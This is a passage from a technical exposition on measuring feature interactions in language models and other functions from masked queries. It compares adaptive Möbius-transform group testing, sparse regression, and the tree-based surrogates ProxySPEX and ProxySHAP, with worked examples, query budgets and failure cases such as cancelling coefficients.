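The same prompt also misled the open model Llama 3.2 3B, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time, but the interactions were different. One of the strongest was among the words "you haven't yet", in the sentence about not having stretched. That sentence gives a reason to leave the lever alone, so it should help the model, but accuracy rose to 20.8% when Kang and colleagues deleted it. Two models can therefore make the same mistake on the same prompt for different reasons, so an auditor has to query each one separately.

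## Choosing each query from earlier replies

In the single-batch design for 100 passages, with 32 bins per sorting and 20 coefficients, about half of the bins are empty. An auditor who reads the replies as they arrive can drop the empty bins and spend the remaining queries on the others. Kang and colleagues suggested adaptive group testing for this in 2024, and Erginbas and colleagues built two algorithms on it in 2026. The Fully-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform follows one bin at a time and uses fewer queries. The Partially-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform splits all bins together and usually needs far fewer rounds. Both are certain to find every AND coefficient, wherever the interactions lie, as long as the replies are exact and coefficients never cancel within a bin.

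### Splitting on one feature at a time

In the simplest version, the auditor splits each bin on a single feature, separating the sets that contain the feature from those that don't. For the four-feature example, f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄, the auditor starts with the full input and takes the features in order, finishing the sets without the feature at each split before those with it.

| Mask | Reply | What the auditor learns |
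|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 4 | All the coefficients add up to 4 |
| 0111 | 5 | Sets without 1 add up to 5, so sets with 1 add up to 4 − 5 = −1 |
| 0011 | 0 | Sets without 1 and 2 add up to 0, so drop them; sets with 2 but not 1 add up to 5 |
| 0101 | 0 | Sets with 2 but not 1 or 3 add up to 0, so drop them; sets with 2 and 3 but not 1 add up to 5 |
| 0110 | 5 | {2, 3} has the coefficient 5, and {2, 3, 4} has 0 |
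| 1011 | −1 | Sets with 1 but not 2 add up to −1; sets with both add up to 0, so drop them |
| 1001 | −1 | Sets with 1 but not 2 or 3 add up to −1; sets with 1 and 3 but not 2 add up to 0, so drop them |
| 1000 | 2 | {1} has the coefficient 2, so {1, 4} has −1 − 2 = −3 |

The auditor finds all three coefficients in eight queries instead of 16. The other 13 sets are in the five bins that add up to zero, so the auditor doesn't have to test those sets separately.

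Dropping a bin also makes later replies easier to interpret. The mask 0101 shows features 2 and 4, so its reply is the sum of the coefficients of ∅, {2}, {4} and {2, 4}. The auditor dropped ∅ and {4} after the previous query, so only {2} and {2, 4} remain. An auditor who knows that d = 2 can skip 0110, because a set that contains features 2 and 3 cannot contain a third.

The number of queries depends on the order of the features. Taking feature 4 first, then 1, 2 and 3, requires ten. No order can require more, because each split takes one query and only bins with a nonzero sum need splitting. After splitting on t features, there are at most 2ᵗ bins, and at most s of them have a nonzero sum. With four features and three coefficients, the total is at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10, where the first 1 is the query for the full input and the other terms count the splits on each feature.

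This is essentially the method that Wendler and colleagues published in 2020, except that they split all the bins on one feature before moving to the next. They prove that their method needs at most ns − s log₂ s + s queries, which is O(sn). For 100 passages and 20 coefficients, this limit is about 1,930. The actual number can be much lower when the sets resemble one another and so share bins for longer. In one of their tests, the function scored groups of sensors in a water network with 100 possible sites. The method found the function's 2,308 coefficients with 76,000 queries, a little over a third of the limit.

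### Splitting on pools

As in the single-batch design, single passages rarely separate small sets, so Erginbas and colleagues split on pools of features instead. A set meets a pool if it contains at least one of the pool's features, and misses it otherwise.

To split a bin on a new pool, the auditor hides that pool and every earlier pool that the bin's sets miss, and shows everything else. The reply is the sum of the coefficients of all sets that miss every hidden pool. This sum covers the bin's sets that miss the new pool, but it can also include sets from other bins, whose coefficients the auditor has to subtract.

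In the four-feature example, an auditor who splits on feature 4 first gets replies of 4 to 1111 and 7 to 1110, so the sets without feature 4 add up to 7 and the sets with it add up to 4 − 7 = −3. To split the bin of sets with feature 4 on feature 1, the auditor queries 0111 and gets 5. That 5 comes entirely from {2, 3}, which is in the other bin, so the sets that contain feature 4 but not feature 1 add up to 5 − 5 = 0.

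In the fully adaptive algorithm, the auditor has already found {2, 3} by this point and subtracts its coefficient. In the partly adaptive algorithm, the auditor has not yet identified {2, 3}. But the reply to the mask 0110, sent in the same round, gives the sum of the coefficients of the sets that contain neither feature 1 nor feature 4. The auditor subtracts that sum, which is 5.

### The fully adaptive algorithm

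In the fully adaptive algorithm, the auditor chooses the pools by binary splitting, separately for each bin. With 100 passages and d = 3, the first pool is passages 1 to 34. The next pool is passages 1 to 17 for the sets that contain a passage from the first pool, and passages 35 to 67 for the rest. The auditor continues this way in each bin until only one set of at most three passages fits all the results. The sum of the bin is then the coefficient of that set.

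The auditor works depth first, which means following one path to its end before starting on another, and always takes the sets that miss a pool before those that meet it. This order is what makes one query per split enough. When the auditor splits a bin, every other coefficient is in one of two positions:

- If its bin came earlier in the order, the auditor has already found it and can subtract it from the reply.
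- If its bin comes later, then at the pool where the two paths separated, its set meets the pool and the current bin's sets miss it. The current query hides that pool, so the coefficient does not contribute to the reply.

After the subtraction, the reply equals the sum over the part of the bin that does not overlap the new pool. The rest of the bin's sum comes from the part that does.

At any depth of the search, each nonzero coefficient is in exactly one bin, so at most s bins need splitting. Binary splitting identifies a set in O(d log(n/d)) tests, so the search has depth O(d log(n/d)). Multiplying the number of bins by the depth gives O(sd log(n/d)) queries, within a factor of about log s of the lower bound.

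If the constant is set to 1, this formula gives a rough estimate of 20 × 3 × log₂(100/3) ≈ 304 queries for the 100-passage example. The auditor can get a firm limit by counting the splits. Binary splitting takes at most 24 tests to find a set of up to three passages, so there are at most 24 levels of splits. The first five levels have at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bins, and the other 19 have at most 20 each. Including the full input, this makes at most 1 + 31 + 380 = 412 queries, about nine times the minimum of 44.

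The auditor has to run almost all of these queries one after another, because choosing the next mask and interpreting the model's reply both require the earlier coefficients.

### The partly adaptive algorithm

In the partly adaptive algorithm, the auditor uses a d-disjunct matrix to fix the list of pools in advance. In each round, the auditor splits every remaining bin on the same pool. Earlier replies determine only which bins to keep. The search is breadth-first because the auditor finishes one level of splits before starting the next.

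Each round gives one equation for each bin. Suppose the auditor is splitting two bins, A and B, on the same pool. Sets from B contribute to the reply for A only if they miss every pool that A's sets miss. If the auditor writes each bin's history as a row of 0s (missed) and 1s (met), B's sets can contribute only if A's row has a 1 wherever B's row does.

Sorting the bins by their number of ones therefore orders the equations so that each contains just one new unknown, which makes the system triangular. The auditor solves the first equation, substitutes the result into the next and continues down the list.

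For the four-feature example, splitting on features 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn takes the same eight masks as before, but in four rounds of two:

| Round | Masks | Replies | Sums of the bins that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111, 0111 | 4, 5 | 5 without feature 1; −1 with it |
| 2 | 0011, 1011 | 0, −1 | 5 with 2 but not 1; −1 with 1 but not 2 |
| 3 | 0101, 1001 | 0, −1 | 5 with 2 and 3 but not 1; −1 with 1 but not 2 or 3 |
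| 4 | 0110, 1000 | 5, 2 | 5 for {2, 3}; 2 for {1}; −3 for {1, 4} |

After the last round, every remaining bin contains exactly one coefficient, because in a d-disjunct matrix no two sets of up to d features overlap the same pools. The auditor then identifies the set of features for each coefficient by elimination, as in group testing.

Known d-disjunct matrices use O(d² log n) pools, which is also the number of rounds. This number does not depend on s, so an audit with 1,000 interactions takes as many rounds as one with ten and the same n and d. Each round queries at most s bins, for a total of O(sd² log n) queries. With the constants set to 1, the 100-passage example needs about 1,200 queries in about 60 rounds.

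These figures are again only rough estimates, and the guaranteed maximum is lower here. Splitting on the 44 pools of the 11 × 11 grid, starting with the rows and columns, takes at most 812 queries in 44 rounds.

### Trading queries for rounds

The table compares the designs for 100 passages, 20 coefficients and interactions of at most three passages. The auditor can query the full input in the same round as the first split.

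| Design | Queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Möbius Transform, single batch | 4,320 | 1 |
| Splitting on one passage at a time | at most about 1,930 | at most 100 |
| Partly adaptive, with the 44 grid pools | at most 812 | at most 44 |
| Fully adaptive | at most 412 | at most 411 |

Unlike the single batch, the three adaptive designs work for any arrangement of the sets. This advantage is probably more important than using fewer queries.

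An adaptive auditor also doesn't need to know s in advance, because extra coefficients lead to more splits. If the 100 passages turned out to have 150 coefficients instead of 20, the fully adaptive limit would rise to 2,656 queries and the partly adaptive one to 5,656, still in 44 rounds.

If the auditor runs out of money halfway through a fully adaptive search, they will have some finished coefficients, but these come from one side of the search and may not be the largest. At the same point in the partly adaptive search, they will have only sums over groups of sets and may not have identified any interactions.

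Erginbas and colleagues also describe a hybrid. The auditor first splits all bins on a shorter list of O(d log n) pools. These are too few to identify each set, but they narrow the candidate features for each set to a number proportional to d. The auditor then runs the fully adaptive search within each remaining bin, and can search several bins in parallel if their sets do not appear in one another's replies. The hybrid uses O(sd log n) queries in O(d log n + sd) rounds. With constants of 1, the 100 passages take about 400 queries in 80 rounds. The hybrid is attractive when s is small, but it needs more rounds as s grows, unlike the partly adaptive algorithm.

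In principle, an auditor may not need several rounds. *Optimal Graph Reconstruction by Counting Connected Components in Induced Subgraphs* (2025) points out that for graphs, where every interaction is a pair, non-adaptive designs reach the best possible growth rate with additive replies. It also finds that they don't if each reply gives only the number of connected components in the queried part of the graph. For larger interactions, Bshouty and Mazzawi prove that a non-adaptive design exists but give no efficient way to construct it. With additive replies, the main benefit of adaptivity is therefore that it gives auditors a method they can run in practice.

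### Coefficients that cancel

Both algorithms depend on the rule that a bin with a sum of zero is empty. The altered four-feature function from the discussion of group testing breaks it:

f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄

The sets with feature 1 add up to zero, so the auditor drops them and finds only {2, 3}. The resulting surrogate, 5x₂x₃, is wrong on the four masks that show feature 1 and hide feature 4. Splitting on feature 4 first would avoid the error by putting {1} and {1, 4} in different bins. Splitting on any other feature first leaves them together in a bin that adds up to zero, so an auditor who picked the order at random would succeed a quarter of the time.

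Erginbas and colleagues show that the algorithms require nonzero sums only for groups of coefficients that can form a bin. In the function 3x₁ + x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₂x₃, the coefficients of {1} and {1, 2, 3} sum to zero, but these sets cannot share a bin without {1, 2}. Any pool that {1, 2} meets but {1} misses must contain feature 2, so {1, 2, 3} meets it too. The coefficients in a bin with all three sets sum to 1, so the auditor keeps it.

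Independent random coefficients almost never cancel, but a language model's coefficients are not independent, and redundancy produces exactly the kind of cancellation that the algorithms cannot handle. Suppose either of two passages can supply the answer:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Hiding passage 1 changes nothing, because passage 2 is still there. The values for the sets containing passage 1 therefore add up to 1 − 1 = 0, and the auditor concludes that only passage 2 matters. Among 100 retrieved passages, such duplicates are probably common.

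One remedy is to reverse the roles of hidden and shown passages. If zᵢ = 1 means that passage i is hidden, the function becomes 1 − z₁z₂. The auditor must first subtract the constant, which would otherwise cancel the interaction and make the first bin sum to zero. This takes one query, since the constant is the reply to the full input. Reversal does not always help, because the same input may contain both duplicates and passages that work only in combination.

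Wendler and colleagues offer another remedy, at a much higher price. Each time the method calls for a reply, the auditor also hides each of the remaining features in turn, multiplies each of these extra replies by a random weight cᵢ, and adds them to the original reply. This multiplies the coefficient of a set by 1 plus the weights of all the features outside the set. In the four-feature function above, the sets with feature 1 then add up to

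3(1 + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) − 3(1 + c₂ + c₃) = 3c₄

which is almost certainly not zero. The auditor can divide the factors out once the sets are known. With 100 passages, one weighted reply can take up to 101 queries. The method also still fails when a sum is zero and remains zero after hiding any one further feature. It therefore works for two duplicate passages but not for three, because hiding one of the duplicates leaves another to supply the answer.

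Wendler and colleagues' tests suggest that cancellation is a practical problem. They simulated bidders in an auction of 98 goods and tried to learn how much each bidder would pay for any combination of goods. For bidders with local interests, the plain method used about 3,000 queries on average, with a mean relative error of 0.57. The weighted version recovered the same type of bidder exactly but needed about 229,000 queries.

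Partial cancellation is not rare in language models, although exact cancellation may be. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open models on the same prompts, using ten words from each prompt as the features. Each model had 58 to 78 interactions that the other lacked, and the positive and negative effects of these interactions largely offset each other. The shared interactions were fewer and cancelled much less. These measurements suggest that small sums can hide large coefficients, but they include OR terms and cover the whole prompt at once, so they do not show how often a particular bin would sum to nearly zero.

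Efficient methods for finding pairwise interactions do not seem to need the non-cancellation assumption. *Polynomial Time Optimal Query Algorithms for Finding Graphs with Arbitrary Real Weights* (Choi, 2013) gives efficient methods that reach the best possible growth rate even when weights have opposite signs. For larger interactions, Erginbas and colleagues say it is still open whether the assumption is needed.

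### Exact replies and the largest order

With real models, a bin's sum is rarely exactly zero, because every bin still contains many tiny coefficients. An auditor who kept every bin with a nonzero sum would soon have far more than s of them and lose the saving in queries. The auditor therefore has to choose a threshold and drop any bin whose sum is below it. Wendler and colleagues used 0.001 in their tests and never split more than 1,000 bins at a time.

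An auditor that uses a threshold can miss large coefficients that nearly cancel. For example, if coefficients of 3 and −2.9 share a bin, their sum is 0.1, which falls below a threshold of 0.2. Errors also build up because each sum depends on subtracting earlier results. Erginbas and colleagues prove their theorems only for exact replies and leave noise to future work. They expect error-tolerant group tests to be particularly useful for the partly adaptive algorithm.

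The auditor also needs a value for d, but guessing too low does not necessarily make it miss a larger interaction. The fully adaptive algorithm keeps searching until every block of features tests negative, so it still finds an interaction of more than d features, using extra queries, unless the auditor saves queries by stopping after finding d of them.

The partly adaptive algorithm needs d to build its matrix, and if d is too small, it may not be able to identify a large set. The auditor will notice, though, because ruling out features never removes a true member, so a set with more than d members always leaves more than d candidates.

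Another difficulty is that many masks hide most of the input under audit. With the grid pools, a set of three passages lies in at most three of the 11 rows and three of the 11 columns, and the auditor hides all the other rows and columns. From round 23 onwards, every mask therefore shows at most nine of the 100 passages. If the model behaves strangely on such fragments, the coefficients will reflect that behaviour. Swapping the hidden and shown passages solves this problem for the later rounds, where each mask then hides at most nine passages, but the early rounds then hide most of the input.

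### Tests on circuits and metabolic networks

Erginbas and colleagues tested the fully adaptive algorithm on two collections of real hypergraphs. In nine digital circuits, the features were logic gates and input terminals, and each wire was an interaction among the gates and terminals it connected. In nine metabolic networks, the features were chemical compounds, and each reaction was an interaction among the compounds involved. The tests excluded reactions involving 20% or more of the compounds. Each simulated query returned the number of wires or reactions whose members were all included in the query.

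The circuits have 211 to 3,611 wires, each connecting at most 17 parts, while the metabolic networks have 29 to 73 reactions, the largest of which involves 331 compounds. Using pools therefore helps much more with the circuits. With constants of 1, sd log₂(n/d) is about 454,000 for the largest circuit, compared with 13.4 million for sn. For the largest metabolic network, the values are about 31,000 and 71,000.

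Every wire and reaction counted as 1 and every reply was exact, so nothing could cancel and the theorem guaranteed success. The tests therefore measured only how many queries were needed when sets overlap as they do in real systems. In separate tests on random hypergraphs, both algorithms' query counts grew with n, s and d roughly as the formulas predict.

None of these tests involved a language model. A model's replies would include small coefficients, rounding and offsetting effects, and the tests on circuits and metabolic networks don't show how many interactions either algorithm would then miss.

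## Random masks and a fitted surrogate

Most auditors choose masks at random, showing or hiding each feature with equal probability. They query the model with a few hundred or a few thousand masks in one batch and fit a simpler function, called a surrogate, to the outputs. They then use this surrogate to estimate the interactions.

Random masks avoid some problems of adaptive search, such as overlooking one of two duplicate passages. If passages 1 and 2 are duplicates, half of all random masks hide passage 2, and on those masks passage 1 matters. The advantage shrinks with more duplicates. If any of ten passages can supply the answer, passage 1 matters only on the one mask in 512 that hides the other nine.

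### Sparse linear regression

The simplest surrogate gives each feature one weight and adds up the weights of the features on show. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a surrogate of this kind, and Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, still use it as one of five methods for tracing a model's statements back through a conversation. The standard fitting procedure is LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise

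½ × (mean squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term is a penalty that sets small weights to exactly zero. The auditor usually chooses λ by cross-validation, fitting the weights on part of the replies, testing them on the rest, and repeating with different parts held back.

If a surrogate has only single-feature terms, adding more masks soon stops improving its fit. In the four-feature example, f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄, the four single-feature parity coefficients account for 3.75 of the total variance of 5.875, so a surrogate without interactions cannot exceed an R² of 0.64. Butler and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they fitted LASSO to language models.

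To include interactions, the auditor can give every pair and triple its own weight. For 100 passages, this makes 166,751 unknown weights, but a few thousand replies give only a few thousand equations, so infinitely many sets of weights fit them all. LASSO can still often find the true weights if few of them are nonzero. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, relies on this idea to recover sparse signals from far fewer measurements than unknowns.

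When LASSO fits parity coefficients to all 16 masks of the small example, the penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by λ and removes any whose absolute value is less than λ. With λ = 0.5 and no penalty on the constant, the coefficient of −0.25 for {1} disappears, those of size 1.25 shrink to 0.75, and those of size 0.75 shrink to 0.25. The auditor can undo the shrinkage by refitting the remaining terms without the penalty.

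### Telling nested sets apart

Compressed sensing works only if the terms vary in sufficiently different ways from mask to mask. Parity terms meet this condition because they are orthogonal. Across 5,000 random masks, the correlation between two parity terms is typically about 0.014.

AND terms are much harder to tell apart, as Erginbas and colleagues show with two nested sets, one of d − 1 features and one that adds a single further feature. Suppose that each mask shows each feature with probability p. Only a mask that shows the whole smaller set and hides the extra feature separates the two terms, and the probability of such a mask is

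p^(d−1) × (1 − p)

Raising p makes the smaller set more likely to be complete, but the larger set is then usually complete as well, so the two terms become nearly identical. Their overlap is √p, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Probability of showing a feature | Overlap | Masks that separate the sets, d = 3 | Masks that separate the sets, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 1 in 47 | 1 in 1,817 |
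| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 32 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 15 |

The usual compressed sensing guarantees require an overlap below about 0.4, so p can be at most about 0.16. At p ≈ 0.16, the number of masks needed grows exponentially with d.

This argument rules out the standard guarantees but not every use of random masks. For interactions of up to three features, an auditor can fit parity coefficients and then convert them to AND coefficients. This requires up to eight parity coefficients for each AND coefficient and magnifies errors somewhat. An auditor with more masks than unknown weights doesn't need sparsity. Ordinary regression then gives the same surrogate in either form, because AND terms and parity terms up to the same order can express the same functions. Thies and colleagues fitted AND terms this way and found the results competitive with those from decision trees, and sometimes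 better, as long as the number of possible sets stayed small.

### A logarithmic number of random queries

For a fixed order and a fixed average error, the number of random masks for a parity fit only has to grow with the logarithm of n, as Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021) prove in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*. They assume that every reply lies between −1 and 1 and that no interaction has more than d features. Previous bounds for the same problem grew roughly as n^d log n at first and later as n^(d−1) log n.

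In this method, the auditor estimates the parity coefficient of every set of up to d features by taking the usual signed average over the random masks instead of all 2ⁿ masks. The auditor then discards all estimates below a threshold and uses the rest as the surrogate.

The logarithm comes from the averaging. With m random masks, the probability that one estimate is off by more than b is at most 2e^(−mb²/2), which shrinks very quickly as m grows. If D is the number of sets, then

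m = (2/b²) × ln(2D/δ)

masks are enough to get every estimate within b of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 100, d = 3, b = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 3,143 masks. Doubling n to 200 makes D eight times as large but raises m only to 3,559.

Discarding the small coefficients is safe only if the sum of their squares is small. The squares of all the coefficients sum to at most 1, but that bound alone would allow 10,000 coefficients of 0.01, all of which the threshold would remove. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili rule this out with a type of inequality that dates from the 1930s. The simplest case is a model without interactions, where some mask makes all the single-feature terms positive at once. Since the reply cannot exceed 1, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to at most 1. A hundred equal coefficients could then be at most 0.01 each, and together they would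 contribute a variance of at most 0.01. The theorem doesn't have to assume sparsity because bounded replies and a low order already imply an approximate form of it.

At the size of a real audit, the guarantee is far too weak to use. For 100 features, order 3, a mean squared error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires at least 190 million masks, over a thousand times as many as brute force. Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck (2022), in *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials*, give a better formula for functions that depend on at most K parity coefficients:

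m = (18K/ε) × ln(2D/δ)

where ε is the mean squared error. With the 141 parity coefficients of the 100-passage example, this still comes to about 399,000. They also prove that the logarithmic growth is the best possible, even for an auditor who chooses the masks. Their lower bound for this example is only 16 queries, so theory leaves a very wide range.

A rough calculation gives a more realistic figure. If the 20 interactions are separate triples of equal strength, they produce 140 parity coefficients besides the constant, each about 0.085 times the standard deviation of the replies. With m masks, the largest chance error among 166,751 estimates is typically about 4.9/√m on the same scale. With 1,329 masks, that error is 0.13, which is too large to distinguish the real coefficients from chance. With 5,315 masks, it falls to 0.067, and the real coefficients begin to be distinguishable. LASSO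 can do better because a coefficient it has already included no longer adds error to the estimates of the others.

These savings are available only to an auditor who accepts a small error on average. An auditor who wants a small error on every mask still needs at least half of the 166,751 queries, by the bound of van Doornmalen and colleagues.

### ProxySPEX

A computer can easily estimate 166,751 coefficients, one for each set of up to three of 100 features. Allowing sets of up to five raises the number to about 79 million, and for inputs of several hundred words it reaches billions. ProxySPEX (Butler et al., 2025) uses decision trees to select which sets to consider, so it doesn't have to list them all.

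A decision tree asks whether the mask shows one particular feature, then asks about another feature depending on the answer, and so on until it reaches a leaf with a predicted reply. In gradient boosting, each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left, and the surrogate is the sum of all the trees. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Draw random masks, showing each feature with probability one half, and query the model.
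2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the replies. Butler and colleagues tried 500 to 5,000 trees with a maximum depth of 3, 5 or no limit, and chose the settings by cross-validation.
3. Compute the parity coefficients of the trees exactly and keep only the largest, about 200 in their tests.
4. Refit the remaining coefficients to the original replies, if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

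Only the first step uses queries. The third step works upwards from the leaves of each tree. Where a tree splits on feature i, the coefficient of a set without i is the average of that set's coefficients on the hidden and shown branches. The coefficient of the same set with i added is half the difference between them (hidden minus shown).

For example, a tree for the term 5x₂x₃ first splits on feature 2 and predicts 0 if the mask hides it. Otherwise it splits on feature 3 and predicts 0 if that feature is hidden and 5 if it is not. The lower split has coefficients 2.5 for the empty set and −2.5 for {3}. Combining these with the 0 on the other branch gives 1.25 for the empty set, −1.25 for {2}, −1.25 for {3} and 1.25 for {2, 3}, which match the coefficients derived algebraically earlier.

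Trees suit this task because of the nesting that Butler and colleagues found among large parity coefficients. They measure this nesting with the direct subset rate. If the largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the set {1, 3} scores one half, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The other three sets score 1, so the average, which is the rate, is 7/8. In their tests, the rate stayed above 80%, and they could build up nearly every set one feature at a time without leaving the list.

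The tree finds the larger sets through the smaller ones. In the four-feature example, features 2 and 3 have the largest single-feature coefficients, so the tree splits on one of them first. If it starts with feature 2, it splits on feature 3 next, because showing feature 3 raises the reply by 5 among the masks that show feature 2. The tree has then found the pair. An isolated AND term also has nonzero parity coefficients on its smaller subsets, unless other terms cancel them.

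### How many masks to draw

Butler and colleagues draw 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for n = 100, a rule they describe as a heuristic. Compressed sensing suggests that the number of masks should grow with the number of nonzero coefficients times the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the number of nonzero coefficients is proportional to n, and there are about n^d candidates, this product is proportional to n log n for a fixed d. But the rule has no term for the actual number of interactions, so for the same n, a prompt with 20 interactions gets as many masks as one with 150.

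Within this range, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on four tasks, and its lead grew with the number of masks. On sentiment analysis and image captioning, it matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The speedup was smaller, about threefold and fivefold, because fitting the trees and extracting the coefficients also takes time. For an auditor who pays for each call, the number of queries matters more than the running time.

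A surrogate can predict accurately even when its list of interactions is still changing. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used SPEX with different numbers of queries to pick eight interactions from a model for tabular data. The list from 100 queries matched 60% of the list from 500. The match rose to 88% with 300 queries and fell to 75% with 400, but simpler models built on these lists predicted about equally well. The tables had fewer than ten features, and so at most 512 masks, so 500 queries were nearly enough to try every mask. With 100 passages, the list is likely to change more, which an auditor can check by refitting the surrogate to random halves of the replies.

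### ProxySHAP

ProxySPEX reports the trees' interactions, which differ from the model's wherever the trees fit badly. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, can correct for this difference. It estimates Shapley, Banzhaf and related interaction indices, all of which are additive, so the model's index is exactly the trees' index plus the index of the residuals (the model's outputs minus the trees' predictions).

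The part that comes from the trees is exact. A leaf contributes its value only if the mask shows certain features and hides certain others, so it is a short product. In a tree for 2x₁ − 3x₁x₄, the leaf with feature 1 shown and feature 4 hidden has the value 2, and the leaf with both shown has the value −1. Their sum is

2x₁(1 − x₄) − x₁x₄ = 2x₁ − 3x₁x₄

Thies and colleagues derive a formula for what each leaf adds to an index, then sum these amounts over the leaves. This method is orders of magnitude faster than extracting parity coefficients, whose number can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth.

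The correction estimates the index of the residuals from the same replies, so it needs no new queries. For the Banzhaf interaction index of a pair, with uniformly random masks, the auditor multiplies each residual by the pair's sign on that mask, averages the results and multiplies by 4. Every reply is used in the estimate for every feature set. If the auditor queried all 2ⁿ masks, the corrected result would be exact even if the trees fit the model poorly.

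With fewer masks, the correction may add more error than it removes. ProxySHAP normally draws masks so that every number of shown features is equally likely. For this design, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate for a Shapley interaction of order k ≥ 2 is at most of the order

M² × n^(k−1) / m

where m is the number of masks and M is the largest absolute value of the function being estimated, here the residual. With 100 features and 5,000 masks, n^(k−1)/m is 0.02 for pairs and 2 for triples. Ignoring constants, the standard error for a triple is then about 1.4 times the largest residual, so the correction is mostly noise. They also show that for some functions the variance really does grow at this rate. Strictly speaking, the theorem requires masks that played no part in fitting the trees. ProxySHAP reuses the same masks for both purposes, which gave better results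 in their tests.

The accuracy of the correction depends heavily on the choice of index and masks. A more general bound in the same paper implies that for Banzhaf interactions and uniformly random masks, the variance is at most 4^k × M²/m, where M is the largest residual, regardless of the number of features n. For triples and 5,000 masks, the standard error is then at most about 0.11M. For AND coefficients, by contrast, the correction for a set can use only masks that hide every feature outside it, and with 100 features a random batch will almost never include one.

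Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, they advise using it only when m is much larger than n^(k−1), which meant budgets above 10,000 in their experiments with medium-sized inputs. An auditor interested in triples should therefore leave out the correction in the 100-passage example.

Tests on 54 datasets, usually with 30 inputs from each, compared ProxySHAP with other methods. ProxySHAP had the lowest error at small budgets, where ProxySPEX had been best, and at large budgets, where the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ had been best. Its error was often lower by orders of magnitude. The tests measured errors in the indices themselves, which is more demanding than measuring R².

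The evidence is weaker for long prompts. Thies and colleagues computed the true values by brute force only for inputs of up to 25 features. For most larger inputs, they used models whose structure gives the true values directly, and many of these were boosted trees, which a tree surrogate naturally fits well. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks and other models not made of trees. The test closest in size to a 100-passage audit used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, on 200 pairs of images and captions with about 60 to 72 features each. The true interactions were unknown, so the test measured how well the explanations predicted the effect of adding and removing features. ProxySHAP without the correction beat both ProxySPEX and a regression method designed for CLIP. With the correction, it took about ten times as long and did no better.

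### Interactions that greedy trees miss

Both methods rely on trees that choose one feature at a time, and some interactions leave no trace in single features. Double negation is a natural example. Suppose a review is positive (+1) when it contains both "never" and "fails" or neither of them, and negative (−1) when it contains only one. With x₁ and x₂ for the two words,

f(x) = 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂

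This is a pure parity. Its only nonzero parity coefficient is 1, for the pair {1, 2}. Showing "never" has no average effect over random masks, because it lowers the score when "fails" is hidden and raises it by the same amount when "fails" is shown. The same is true of "fails".

A greedy tree splits on the feature most correlated with the reply. For this function, neither word correlates with the reply until the tree has split on the other, so both look like the irrelevant words. With 100 features, the splits are therefore close to random. A balanced tree on 5,000 masks runs out of data after about 12 levels, and about 77% of paths with 12 randomly chosen features include neither word.

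Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, turned this argument into a theorem. A function passes their test if the sets with nonzero parity coefficients can be listed in an order where each set adds at most one new feature. The sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3} pass, while {1, 2} alone fails. If a function fails, greedy trees need a number of random masks that grows exponentially with n. If it passes, and its coefficients have no special relationship that makes them cancel, about 2^r × log n masks are enough, where r is the number of features that affect the output. That number is small for r = 5 but not for r = 45, roughly the number of passages that 20 scattered interactions might involve.

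The masks contain enough information in both cases. Tan and colleagues show that the best possible tree would need only a logarithmic number of masks even for a pure parity, but finding that tree takes too much computation. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili's estimates would also detect the pair, since they check every set separately. The greedy search therefore causes the failure, and an auditor can try another fitting method on the same replies without making more queries.

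A weak single-feature effect helps a greedy tree find an interaction only a little. If the single-feature coefficient that should lead the tree to the interaction has size α, Tan and colleagues show that greedy trees need at least on the order of 1/α² masks, or around 10,000 when α = 0.01. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) finds the same pattern in an earlier experiment with simulated genetic data. Among interactions of equal strength, random forests, which average many trees, more readily detected those whose features also had strong individual effects.

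In practice, more data may not be enough for random forests to capture the effect of variables that matter only jointly. In *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) simulated a function of six continuous variables, two of which mattered only jointly. With 500 samples, ordinary random forests had a mean squared error of 0.52. The error was 0.15 for a variant that can split on two variables at once and 0.20 for one that makes a random split before each chosen split. Ordinary forests given a million samples still did worse than either variant with 5,000. With 100 features, however, both variants would have to try many more combinations to find the right pair.

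Boosted trees have the same weakness. Butler and colleagues report that the trees did poorly on artificial functions built from ten random five-feature interactions, with none of the smaller subsets included. Their hierarchy measurements suggest that such functions are uncommon in real models. The coefficients for those measurements came from SPEX, which can find isolated parities, so the high subset rate is not just a result of using trees. But they measured that rate on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, and an average above 80% is consistent with some isolated interactions.

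To look for pure parities, an auditor can also hide each feature separately from the full input, which takes 101 queries for 100 passages. Hiding any one member of a parity reverses the parity's sign, so these queries reveal all the members unless other effects cancel the change. The auditor can then add every pair and triple of the affected features to the regression. These masks would miss duplicated passages, whose effects appear only when several are hidden together, but the random masks cover many of those cases.

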